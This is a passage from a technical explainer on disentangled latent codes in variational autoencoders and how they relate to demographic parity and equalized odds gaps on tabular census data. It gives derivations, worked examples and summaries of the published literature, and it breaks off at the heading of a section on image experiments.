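# Disentangled latent codes in variational autoencoders and demographic parity gaps on tabular data

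## Variational autoencoders, disentanglement and demographic parity

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that learn to compress each record in a dataset into a short list of numbers, called its latent code $z$, and to rebuild the record from that code. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the design in 2013. VAEs were first used on images, but analysts now also use them on tables to fill in missing values, flag odd records or produce synthetic ones. A classifier can also use the codes as input instead of the raw columns.

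Some VAEs are trained with an extra penalty to encourage disentanglement, meaning that each coordinate of the code captures at most one factor of variation in the data. For pictures of simple shapes, size would go in one coordinate and horizontal position in another. For records about people, sex or race would ideally have its own coordinate, which a classifier predicting something else could then ignore. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) made this argument for images in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*. Tables are a harder case because sex is correlated with marital status, occupation and income. The question is how disentanglement on tabular data affects the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable prediction.

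### One row through a VAE

The most common test dataset in this literature is Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* page lists 48,842 people and 14 features. The task is to predict whether a person earns over 50,000 dollars a year. The first row in Hugging Face's *uci adult income*, a copy of the table, describes a white man aged 39 with a bachelor's degree. He has never married, does clerical work for a state government 40 hours a week, and earns 50,000 dollars or less. The income entry is the label $y$, and the rest of the row is $x$.

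A neural network takes numbers as input, so each category becomes its own column of zeros and ones. For example, "State-gov" is encoded as a 1 in one of nine employer columns and a 0 in the other eight. Age and hours are rescaled to mean zero and variance one. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, prepared the Adult dataset this way and got about 100 columns, which their VAEs compressed to a code of 10 coordinates.

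The first network, the encoder, does not turn the clerk's row into a single point. It outputs a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2(x)$ for each of the ten coordinates, and together these describe a small cloud of plausible codes, the posterior:

$$q(z|x) = \prod_{j} \mathcal{N}\big(z_j \,|\, \mu_j(x), \sigma_j^2(x)\big)$$

During training the VAE draws one code at random from this cloud and passes it to the second network, the decoder, which outputs a guess at all 100 columns. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the following quantity, averaged over all rows:

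$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term measures reconstruction. It is high when the decoder, given the clerk's code, assigns high probability to 39, "State-gov", "Never-married" and so on. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Here it compares the clerk's cloud with the prior $p(z)$, a fixed bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate, all coordinates independent. For bell curves the divergence has a simple form:

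$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\big)$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 for every row therefore adds nothing to the KL term, but it also gives the decoder no information about the row. If the encoder instead places the clerk at mean 1.5 with variance 0.1 on some coordinate, the KL term rises by about 1.83, and training will favour this only if the reconstruction term improves by more than that. This limits how much information about a row the code can hold, so encoding some details can mean leaving out others.

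Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, after training, most studies use the vector of means $\mu(x)$ as the code instead of a random draw. This choice affects how to interpret the penalties below.

### How the disentangling variants change the objective

The β-VAE, the oldest of the variants, multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1:

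$$\mathcal{L}_{\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Roy and colleagues set β to 4. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) reports that published values for images run from 4 to 250. It also explains that a high β pushes every latent mean towards 0 and every latent variance towards 1, until the code hardly depends on the row.

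It is not obvious why a heavier KL term should separate factors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, answered by splitting the term into three. Let $n$ be the index of a row picked at random, and let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes over the whole table, all the clouds pooled together. Then the average KL term equals

$$\underbrace{I_q(z;n)}_{\text{index-code mutual information}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{dimension-wise KL}}$$

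The index-code mutual information measures how much a code reveals about which row it came from. Total correlation measures how far the coordinates are from being independent, where zero means fully independent. Penalizing the dimension-wise KL keeps the distribution of each coordinate, taken alone, close to the bell curve of the prior. Chen and colleagues attribute the β-VAE's success to its penalty on total correlation. But the β-VAE penalizes all three terms more heavily, so its codes also lose information about the row as their coordinates become more independent.

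Two variants raise the price of total correlation alone. They are the β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues and the FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, developed independently:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

The plain VAE objective already includes the total correlation with weight 1, so a β-TCVAE with weight β on that term has the same objective as a FactorVAE with γ = β − 1. The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, since computing it exactly would require a pass through the entire table at every step. Kim and Mnih take a batch of codes and shuffle each coordinate separately across the rows, which removes any dependence between coordinates but preserves each one's distribution. They train a second network to distinguish shuffled codes from real ones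 and compute the estimate from its odds. Chen and colleagues instead reweight the codes in each batch, which requires no second network but gives a biased estimate.

For codes that follow a joint bell curve there is an exact formula, which *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) states in terms of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{TC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log|\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma)| - \log|\Sigma|\big)$$

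For two coordinates with variance 1, the total correlation is about 0.51 when their correlation is 0.8, 0.14 when it is 0.5, and 0 when it is 0. A low total correlation does not by itself make a code useful. Kim and Mnih note that a VAE that encodes every row as the prior distribution has zero total correlation, but its code carries no information.

The DIP-VAE of Kumar and colleagues works on covariances, which are easier to compute. Its first version penalises the covariance matrix of the means:

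$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIP-I}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} - \lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mu(x))\big]_{ij}^2 - \lambda_d\sum_i\big(\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mu(x))\big]_{ii}-1\big)^2$$

The $\lambda_{od}$ sum pushes the covariance between different coordinates towards 0, and the $\lambda_d$ sum keeps each coordinate's variance near 1. DIP-VAE-II applies the same form of penalty to the covariance of the sampled codes $z$, which includes the encoder's own variance, so it can leave a surplus coordinate inactive, whereas DIP-VAE-I keeps all of them active. In both versions, covariance measures only linear relations. If one coordinate were the square of another, the two could have zero covariance and still be completely dependent.

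The weights vary widely between papers. Roy and colleagues ran DIP-VAE-II with $\lambda_{od}$ = 10 and $\lambda_d$ = 100 on all their tables, including one on wine quality. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) reports weights 200 times smaller, 0.05 and 0.5, for a table of white wines. Results under the same method name may therefore come from rather different models.

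Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained over 14,000 models on eight image datasets and found that the penalties did not consistently make the coordinates independent. As they strengthened the penalty in the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, the total correlation of randomly drawn codes fell, but that of the means rose substantially. Only DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the means directly, kept their total correlation consistently low. Later classifiers usually receive the means, so a low total correlation in the training log may not describe the classifier's input.

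The same paper proves a more basic limit. Any code with independent coordinates can be remapped, one to one, in infinitely many ways that keep its overall distribution the same but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. The simplest case is two independent bell-curve coordinates, say one for sex and one for working hours, rotated by 45 degrees. Each new coordinate mixes sex with hours, yet the total correlation is still zero and a suitably adjusted decoder reconstructs the data equally well. The data give no reason to prefer the unmixed version. If training finds it anyway, the cause is assumptions built into the networks or some structure in that particular dataset.

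### The sensitive attribute is missing from every formula

None of these objectives includes the sensitive attribute $a$, the characteristic that defines the groups compared. It enters only as part of $x$, and the VAE treats the two sex columns like any others. Deleting those columns does not remove all information about sex, because Adult also has a relationship column whose values include "Wife" and "Husband", according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository listing. The second person in the table, a self-employed executive aged 50, is a "Husband", and the reconstruction term rewards any code from which the decoder can recover that value.

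The total correlation penalty offers no protection either, because it measures dependence among the coordinates, not between the coordinates and $a$. If all ten coordinates are independent of one another, the total correlation is zero, even when one of them records sex perfectly. A large β reduces all the information in the code, which may include information about sex, but it first removes whatever contributes least to reconstruction, whether or not it is sensitive. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, observe that a FactorVAE may separate its coordinates without giving users a way to isolate the attributes of interest, so they train their own VAE with group labels.

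### Scores for disentanglement

Researchers grade a trained code by comparing it with the true factors behind the data. Four scores recur.

The mutual information gap, or MIG, comes from Chen and colleagues. For each factor $v_k$, it takes the coordinate that shares the most information with the factor and the runner-up, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$, its total information content. The score is the average over the $K$ factors:

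$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j^{(k)}} I(z_j;v_k)\Big)$$

Here $j^{(k)}$ is the best coordinate for factor $k$. Separated attribute predictability (SAP) is similar but uses prediction instead of information. Kumar and colleagues predict each factor from one coordinate at a time, then average the gap in predictive score between the best and second-best coordinates across factors.

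Modularity and DCI disentanglement both score each coordinate of the code by how closely it is tied to a single factor. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) gives a coordinate the full modularity score if it shares information with only one factor, and lowers the score according to the squared information it shares with the others. DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) uses a model trained to predict the factors from the code. It measures how important each coordinate is for predicting each factor, and penalises a coordinate whose importance is spread over several factors.

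For fairness, it matters whether one coordinate captures several factors. If a coordinate holds both sex and occupation, nobody can discard the sex without the occupation. Kumar and colleagues concede that a high SAP score does not rule out such a coordinate, and neither does a high MIG. Modularity and DCI do penalise it, but by different amounts. Suppose a coordinate's mutual information with three factors is 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Ridgeway and Mozer's formula gives it a high modularity of 0.875, but if its importances are in the same 2:1:0 ratio, its DCI score is only about 0.42. Ridgeway and Mozer also note that modularity does not measure coverage, so a code may score well and still omit a factor.

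All four scores need the true value of every factor for every record. These values are known for dSprites, a set of computer-drawn images, because its makers chose each shape, size, rotation and position, but nobody knows them for a census row. The columns cannot stand in for the factors because they overlap heavily (Adult stores education twice, as a word and as a number), and DCI assumes independent factors, as Roy and colleagues point out before proposing a substitute based on groups of columns. In 2018, Kim and Mnih saw only one workable check when the factors are unknown, which was to move one coordinate at a time and look at how the output picture changes. Even this check is awkward to apply to a table row.

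### Two measures of a gap between groups

Let $\hat{y}$ be the prediction of a downstream predictor, a classifier trained on the code after the encoder is fixed, with $\hat{y}=1$ for "over 50,000 dollars". The demographic parity gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{DP}} = \big|P(\hat{y}=1\,|\,a=1) - P(\hat{y}=1\,|\,a=0)\big|$$

The demographic parity gap does not depend on whether the predictions are correct. The equalized odds gap accounts for correctness by comparing the groups' true positive rates (the share of actual high earners predicted to be high earners) and false positive rates (the share of everyone else predicted to be high earners). Both gaps are calculated from yes-or-no predictions, so moving the cut-off that turns a score into a yes can change either one.

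Here are invented counts for 200 men and 100 women. Predictors A and B treat the men identically and differ only on the women.

| Group | People | Actual high earners | Correct "high" predictions | Mistaken "high" predictions | Share predicted high | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, A and B | 200 | 60 | 48 | 14 | 31% | 80% | 10% |
| Women, A | 100 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 17% | 80% | 10% |
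| Women, B | 100 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 31% | 100% | 23% |

Predictor A has a demographic parity gap of 14 percentage points and an equalized odds gap of zero. Its error rates are the same for both sexes, so the parity gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates, the shares whose true label is positive (30% of the men and 10% of the women). A perfect predictor would have a larger parity gap of 20 points. Predictor B has no parity gap, but its true positive rates differ by 20 points between the sexes and its false positive rates differ by 13. A paper that reports a smaller gap therefore has to specify which gap it measured, and it helps to check the base rates before interpreting the number.

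### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The code encodes sex" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The code $z$ can contain information about the group $a$, meaning that the two are statistically dependent. The usual test is to train a classifier, called a probe, to predict $a$ from $z$. Beating guessing on fresh data establishes the dependence, but failing to do so doesn't rule it out, because the probe may just be poor. Creager and colleagues note that if $z$ and $a$ are independent, every predictor built on the code alone satisfies demographic parity.

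It can also mean that the group information sits in its own coordinates, separate from everything else. Disentanglement is meant to achieve this separation, but a successful probe does not show that it has. Ten coordinates might each differ slightly between men and women, so that a probe using all ten predicts sex easily even though no single coordinate predicts it well. Deleting any one of them would then remove little of the information about sex.

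It can also mean that a predictor uses the group information in the code, so that $\hat{y}$ shifts with $a$. A code can hold sex in one clean coordinate that an income classifier gives no weight. Locatello and colleagues (2019) explain when to expect this. If the sensitive factor is independent of the label, the best possible classifier can ignore the coordinate that holds it. Their image experiments satisfy that condition by design. In Adult, income and sex are not independent, so a clean sex coordinate may be very useful to a classifier trained for accuracy.

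## Theory: how group information in a code becomes a gap in predictions

### A code without group information

If the code $z$ is independent of the sensitive attribute $a$, no downstream predictor that sees only the code can have a demographic parity gap. Such a predictor gives each code some probability $h(z)$ of a positive prediction, which for most classifiers is either 0 or 1. The share of a group that receives the positive prediction is the average of $h$ over that group's codes:

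$$P(\hat{y}=1\,|\,a) = \int h(z)\,p(z\,|\,a)\,dz$$

Independence means that $p(z|a) = p(z)$ in both groups, so the two integrals are equal and the gap is zero. The proof puts no condition on $h$, so it covers both linear models and deep networks. It fails if the predictor also receives $a$ or uses a different cut-off for each group. On a finite test set, the measured gap will differ a little from zero by chance.

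Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) call this condition marginal invariance in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* They distinguish it from class-conditional invariance, where, among people with the same true label, the code has the same distribution in every group. Repeating the integral separately for high earners and for everyone else shows that class-conditional invariance makes the equalized odds gap zero.

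The two conditions respond differently when base rates change. Write $\pi_a$ for the base rate in group $a$. The codes of that group are then a mixture:

$$p(z|a) = \pi_a\,p(z\,|\,y=1,a) + (1-\pi_a)\,p(z\,|\,y=0,a)$$

If more women become high earners, the mix of high-earner and low-earner codes among women shifts, and a code that had marginal invariance can lose it even with the same encoder. A parity gap of zero on one year's census therefore may not carry over to the next. Parikh and colleagues prove that class-conditional invariance still holds if the distribution of rows within each group and label stays the same.

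A predictor can have no gap even when its code contains a lot of group information, so the converse of the first result is false. The predictor may ignore the coordinates that hold this information, but it can also use one of them and still have no gap. Suppose one coordinate follows a bell curve centred at 0.8 for men and at −0.8 for women, with the same spread. A predictor that accepts everyone for whom this coordinate is above 1 or below −1 accepts the same share of men and women, because the two curves are mirror images around zero.

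Parikh and colleagues argue that being able to recover group membership from a code does not by itself explain unfairness. A code may consist entirely of task-relevant features and still reveal the group if those features are more common in one group than in the other.

### The largest gap a code allows

If every possible predictor that uses the code has a zero gap, the code is independent of group membership; testing a single predictor is not enough to show this. If some region of code space held a larger share of the men than of the women, a predictor that outputs yes in that region and no elsewhere would have a gap.

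The same reasoning gives an upper bound. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any one region $S$:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_{S}\,\big|P(z\in S\,|\,a=1) - P(z\in S\,|\,a=0)\big|$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two groups' code distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any region of the code space. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The codes for which a predictor outputs "yes" form one such region, so the predictor's demographic parity gap cannot exceed the TV. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) uses this bound, $\Delta_{\text{DP}} \le \mathrm{TV}$, to justify training an encoder against an adversary, a second network trained to predict the group from the code. If the best adversary does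 badly, every downstream predictor must have a small gap.

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, express the limit through the balanced error rate (BER), the average of a group classifier's error rates in the two groups. For the best possible group classifier they prove

$$\Delta_{\text{DP}} \le 1 - 2\,\mathrm{BER}^{*}$$

and they show that the bound is tight. The predictor that reaches it is the group classifier itself, which answers yes whenever the code makes group 1 at least as likely as it is in the population.

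A probe therefore gives only a lower limit on the largest gap that a predictor using the code can have. A probe with a balanced error rate of 20% is itself a predictor with a gap of 60 percentage points, but a better probe might have a gap of 80. The error rate has to be balanced because raw accuracy can be misleading when the groups differ in size. In a table with two men for every woman, a probe that always predicts "man" is right 67% of the time, but its balanced error rate is 50%, the same as random guessing.

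Some papers report the mutual information between $z$ and $a$ instead. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, prove that a cap on this quantity also caps the gap of every predictor. McNamara and colleagues give an explicit version in terms of $H(a|z)$, the uncertainty about the group, in bits, that remains once the code is known:

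$$\Delta_{\text{DP}} \le 1 - \frac{H_b^{-1}\big(H(a|z)\big)}{\max\big(P(a=1),\,P(a=0)\big)}$$

Here $H_b^{-1}(h)$ is the probability, at most one half, at which a biased coin has an entropy of $h$ bits. Small amounts of information allow large gaps. With two equal groups and a code that holds 0.1 bit about $a$, the remaining uncertainty is 0.9 bits and the bound is 0.37. A one-bit code that matches the group for 68% of people reaches this bound. It holds 0.1 bit about $a$, and a predictor that repeats it has a gap of 37 points.

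### From a correlation to a gap

Total variation is hard to estimate for a code with ten coordinates, whereas anyone can compute the correlation between one coordinate and $a$. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, convert that correlation into a distance between groups. Let a coordinate have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $r$ with a binary $a$, and let $p$ be the share of people with $a=1$. Then the group means $m_1$ and $m_0$ satisfy

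$$|m_1 - m_0| = \frac{|r|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This is an exact equality. The covariance between the coordinate and $a$ is $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)$, and the variance of $a$ is $p(1-p)$. Substituting both into the definition of correlation gives the formula.

With equal groups the separation is $2|r|\sigma$, so a correlation of 0.8 puts the means 1.6 standard deviations apart. The same correlation implies a larger separation when one group is small. At $r = 0.1$, the means are 0.2 standard deviations apart for equal groups but 0.46 apart when one group makes up 5% of the table, so a low correlation is weaker evidence that the means are close when one group is a small minority.

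The formula describes averages, whereas a demographic parity gap is a difference in decision rates. Bingham and colleagues prove that whenever $r$ is not zero, some cut-off on the coordinate produces a gap, but they do not prove this for every cut-off, and the gap can be small. For example, if women and men form two groups of equal size, and 1% of the women have the value 100 while everyone else has 0, the means differ by 1 and the correlation is about 0.07, yet no cut-off gives a gap above one percentage point.

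A correlation of zero doesn't guarantee equal acceptance rates either. If a coordinate is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but with standard deviation 1 among men and 0.5 among women, its correlation with sex is zero. A predictor that accepts anyone with a value above 1 still accepts 16% of the men and 2% of the women. Unlike correlation, total variation reflects this difference in spread.

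### Unfair predictions from independent factors

None of these bounds involves the label $y$, but a predictor learns to use or ignore group information by fitting labels. Locatello and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 of their 2019 fairness paper that an optimal classifier can violate parity even when $y$ and $a$ are independent.

The proof is a counterexample with three yes-or-no variables, $y$, $a$ and $x = \min(y, a)$, of which only $x$ is observed. For example, $y$ could be whether a person has a qualification, and $a$ whether they live in a region that keeps a register of qualifications. Then $x$ is whether they appear in the register. Half the people have the qualification, half live in the region, and the two facts are independent.

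Everyone in the register has the qualification, and so do one third of the people missing from it. The theorem concerns a classifier that reproduces these probabilities, predicting yes for everyone listed and for a random third of the rest. Outside the region, where no one is listed, it predicts yes for one third of people. Inside the region, half the people are listed, so it predicts yes for that half and a third of the other half, which is two thirds in total. The gap is 33 percentage points. An ordinary classifier, which picks the likelier label, would predict no for everyone unlisted and have a gap of 50 points.

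Locatello and colleagues call the classifier in the theorem "perfect", but only in the sense that it matches the probabilities $p(y|x)$. A classifier that was always right would output $y$ itself and have no gap, because $y$ is independent of $a$. The counterexample works because the register has lost the information about qualifications outside the region, and no encoder can restore it. Locatello and colleagues concede that disentanglement may not help in such a case. They therefore add a more practical reason for unfairness, which is that a real predictor may fail to undo the mixing of $y$ and $a$ in the data even when the data would allow it. This second reason matters more for their image experiments.

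The case for disentanglement rests on a short derivation. Suppose the code has one part $z_y$ that depends only on $y$ and another part $z_a$ that depends only on $a$. If $y$ and $a$ are independent, then

$$p(y\,|\,z_y, z_a) = p(y\,|\,z_y)$$

The best classifier's predictions then depend on $z_y$ alone, and the gap is zero. The derivation is sound but requires both the clean separation and the independence of $y$ from $a$. Locatello and colleagues leave dependent factors out of scope.

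### When the label depends on the group

The derivation does not cover Adult, where income and sex are related. In the earlier invented example of 200 men and 100 women, if $z_y$ is a yes-or-no signal identical to the output of predictor A and $z_a$ records sex, the code is perfectly separated.

A predictor that ignores $z_a$ and repeats $z_y$ is predictor A, so ignoring the group coordinate still leaves a parity gap of 14 points. For any predictor with equal error rates in both groups, the gap follows from the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the base rates:

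$$\Delta_{\text{DP}} = |\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}| \cdot |\pi_1 - \pi_0| = 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$$

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds can never have a larger parity gap than a classifier that is always right. This follows from the formula because the first factor is at most 1.

A predictor trained for accuracy would use $z_a$. Among people with a positive signal, 48 of the 62 men (77%) are high earners, but only 8 of the 17 women (47%) are. The most accurate rule is therefore to follow the signal for men and predict no for every woman. This rule misclassifies all 10 high-earning women, which is one error fewer than following the signal for women too, and it widens the parity gap from 14 points to 31.

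A mixed code with the same information allows the same rule, but a separate sex coordinate makes the rule easier to learn. The outcome depends on the goal the predictor is built for. Someone who wants parity can use the separate coordinate to remove group information, though this lowers accuracy when base rates differ. A predictor trained for accuracy can use the coordinate to discriminate.

Correlated factors are also harder to disentangle in the first place. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove that a VAE whose prior treats the coordinates as independent, as the standard one does, can match the data distribution only if its code mixes the correlated factors. The proof assumes a smooth one-to-one map between true factors and code. If the code had one coordinate per factor, the decoder would generate combinations that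 are rare or absent in the data, which would lower the likelihood the model assigns to the data. The training objective may therefore be biased against disentanglement on the kind of data that fairness research uses.

How the factors mix can matter a great deal. As an illustration, suppose age and savings, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, follow a joint bell curve with correlation 0.5. A code that stores each in its own coordinate has a total correlation of 0.14, so a penalty on total correlation pushes training away from it. At least two mixed codes have a total correlation of zero:

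- Code A stores age, and savings relative to what is typical at that age.
- Code B stores savings, and age relative to what is typical at that level of savings.

Codes A and B match the prior equally well, a suitable decoder can rebuild the data from either, and no penalty on dependence among coordinates favours A over B. If the coordinate that looks like age is deleted, code A is left with a coordinate that is independent of age, so every predictor that uses only this coordinate has a zero gap. Code B is left with savings, and a predictor that accepts people with above-median savings will accept two thirds of the older half and one third of the younger half.

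### The same information in two codes

A second invented example, which comes from none of the papers, separates the effect of the information in a code from the effect of its arrangement. Take two groups of equal size and a code with two independent coordinates:

- $z_1$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups.
- $z_2$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.6, centred at 0.8 in one group and at −0.8 in the other.

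Over the whole population, $z_2$ also has mean 0 and variance 1. The total correlation is zero, and $z_2$ contains all the group information. Its correlation with the group is 0.8 and its group means are 1.6 apart, consistent with the separation formula.

Let a predictor answer yes when $z_1 + w z_2 > 0$. In each group this sum follows a bell curve with mean $\pm 0.8w$ and variance $1 + 0.36w^2$, so with $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve the gap is

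$$\Delta_{\text{DP}}(w) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.8\,w}{\sqrt{1+0.36\,w^2}}\right) - 1$$

| Weight on $z_2$ | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|
| $w = 0$ | 0 |
| $w = 0.5$ | 0.30 |
| $w = 1$ | 0.51 |
| $w = 2$ | 0.69 |
| $z_2$ alone | 0.82 |

Predictors that use the same code, with perfect separation and zero total correlation, can have any demographic parity gap from 0 to 0.82. No predictor can exceed 0.82 because it is the total variation distance between the groups' codes.

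Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each new coordinate mixes the neutral factor with the group. Both coordinates still have variance 1, and their covariance is zero because it equals half the difference between the variances of $z_2$ and $z_1$. A covariance penalty like DIP-VAE's is therefore the same for both codes. Their total correlation differs, because $z_2$ has two peaks over the whole population and so is not Gaussian. By numerical integration, the rotated code has a total correlation of about 0.04, roughly that of two jointly Gaussian coordinates with a correlation of 0.26. FactorVAE's penalty could therefore in principle favor the original code, but the difference is small.

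The rotated code offers exactly the same linear predictors, since $z_1 + w z_2$ is proportional to $(1+w)u_1 + (w-1)u_2$. The fair predictor is still there, as the rule $u_1 > u_2$, and so is the one with a gap of 0.82. The codes differ once somebody deletes a coordinate:

| Coordinates kept | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| $z_1$ and $z_2$ | 0.82 |
| $z_1$ only | 0 |
| $u_1$ and $u_2$ | 0.82 |
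| $u_1$ only, or $u_2$ only | 0.51 |

### Where the arrangement of the code makes a difference

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu et al., 2022) proves a general form of the rotation example. If one code is an invertible linear transformation of another, and the maximum-likelihood linear predictor is unique, then fitting it without regularisation gives the same predictions on both codes, and therefore the same demographic parity gap. Disentanglement can change the gap only if something restricts the predictor or the code.

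Deleting coordinates is the most direct restriction, but somebody first has to find the right ones, which normally takes group labels. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, automate the choice for classifiers that are not VAEs. Their method compares how much each coordinate varies within label classes, $V^{(y)}$, with how much it varies within groups, $V^{(s)}$, and computes

$$b_j = \frac{V_j^{(s)}}{V_j^{(y)} + V_j^{(s)}}$$

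The classifier keeps the coordinates for which $b_j$ exceeds 0.5. In the invented example, where $y$ is positive exactly when $z_1 > 0$, the formula gives 0.73 for $z_1$ and 0.26 for $z_2$, so the classifier keeps only the neutral coordinate. On the rotated code, the formula gives 0.50 for both and so does not distinguish between them. FairSplit avoids this problem by training the encoder along with the mask and penalising dependence between the kept coordinates and the group. This lets the encoder rearrange the code, which an encoder fixed in advance cannot do.

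Shkabrii and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the difference between the groups' mean scores, before any cut-off, for a linear classifier on the kept coordinates. The bound grows with the square root of the number of kept coordinates and with the square root of a measure of their dependence on $a$. Equal mean scores do not ensure equal decisions, however. The coordinate with different spreads for men and women had equal means and still produced a gap of 14 points.

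Training may also remove coordinates from a predictor if it penalises the number used. In the example, where $y$ depends on $z_1$ alone, a linear predictor restricted to one coordinate of the original code would use $z_1$ and have no gap. On the rotated code it would have to use $u_1$ or $u_2$, with a gap of 0.51. The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, has a similar effect, because this sum is 1 for the fair direction in the original code and 1.41 in the rotated one. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so it gives the same predictions for both codes. Decision trees split on one coordinate at a time and are therefore sensitive to rotation. This is relevant to the results of Locatello and colleagues, who used gradient-boosted trees as downstream predictors.

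Sparsity helps here only because the label $y$ does not depend on the group $a$. If $y$ depends on $a$, the group coordinate may be among the most useful for predicting $y$, in which case a sparse predictor will keep it.

A small training sample can also create a gap. Suppose the target is $z_1$ plus noise of variance 1, and ordinary least squares estimates the weights from 50 examples. The weight on $z_2$ should be zero, but chance gives it a typical size of 0.14, which produces a gap of 9 points. With 5,000 examples, the typical gap falls below 1 point. If the code is separated, a sparse method could set the weight to zero from the start. In a simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, the lasso on a disentangled code predicted better than the alternatives when only 5% of the factors mattered and samples were very small, but the advantage disappeared as the sample grew. They measured prediction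 error, not fairness, so the benefit for the gap is an inference.

Many common predictors cannot benefit from a separated code in this way. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, study learners whose predictions stay the same when all the inputs are rotated. Any neural network with a fully connected first layer is such a learner if its initial weights have no preferred direction and it learns by plain gradient descent. The network then has the same distribution of predictions, and therefore of gaps, on the original and rotated codes at every sample size.

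Warmuth and colleagues also prove that these learners are inefficient when only one input matters. With $d$ inputs, $m \times d$ training examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, their expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at least

$$\frac{d-1}{d}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+m}$$

For a ten-coordinate code with 50 examples and noise variance 1, the bound is 0.15. Methods that favour sparse solutions can do much better. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, is not rotation invariant, but in their analysis it moves away from sparse solutions and fits the noise before the signal. Switching from plain gradient descent to Adam is therefore unlikely to give a separated code an advantage.

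Finally, a disentangling penalty can reduce the gap by shrinking the code, whether or not it separates anything. The code depends on $a$ only through the row $x$, so it cannot hold more information about the group than about the row. Gupta and colleagues use the fact that the average KL term of the VAE is an upper limit on the information about the row:

$$I(z;a) \le I(z;x) \le \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\big]$$

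A large β in a β-VAE lowers the right-hand side, which reduces the largest possible gap. But the bound is only useful when the code carries almost no information about the input. With two equal groups, this inequality alone guarantees a gap of no more than 10 percentage points only if the average KL term is at most about 0.005. The clerk's single coordinate in the first example has a KL term of 1.83.

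The inequality also applies only to randomly drawn codes, not to the means that downstream predictors usually receive. Suppose an encoder gives one coordinate a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.01 for men and −0.01 for women. The coordinate's KL term is 0.00005, and a predictor that uses random draws of it can have a gap of at most 0.8 percentage points. A predictor that uses the means can have a gap as large as 100 points, because the sign of the mean reveals each person's sex.

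## Image experiments with known factors

The claim that disentanglement makes predictions fairer comes from a large experiment on images. Locatello and colleagues (2019) knew every factor that generated each image, so they could score how disentangled a code was, measure how unfair the predictors trained on it were, and test whether the two were correlated. Their target and sensitive attribute were independent of each other, which is rarely true in census data.

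### The 2019 experiment

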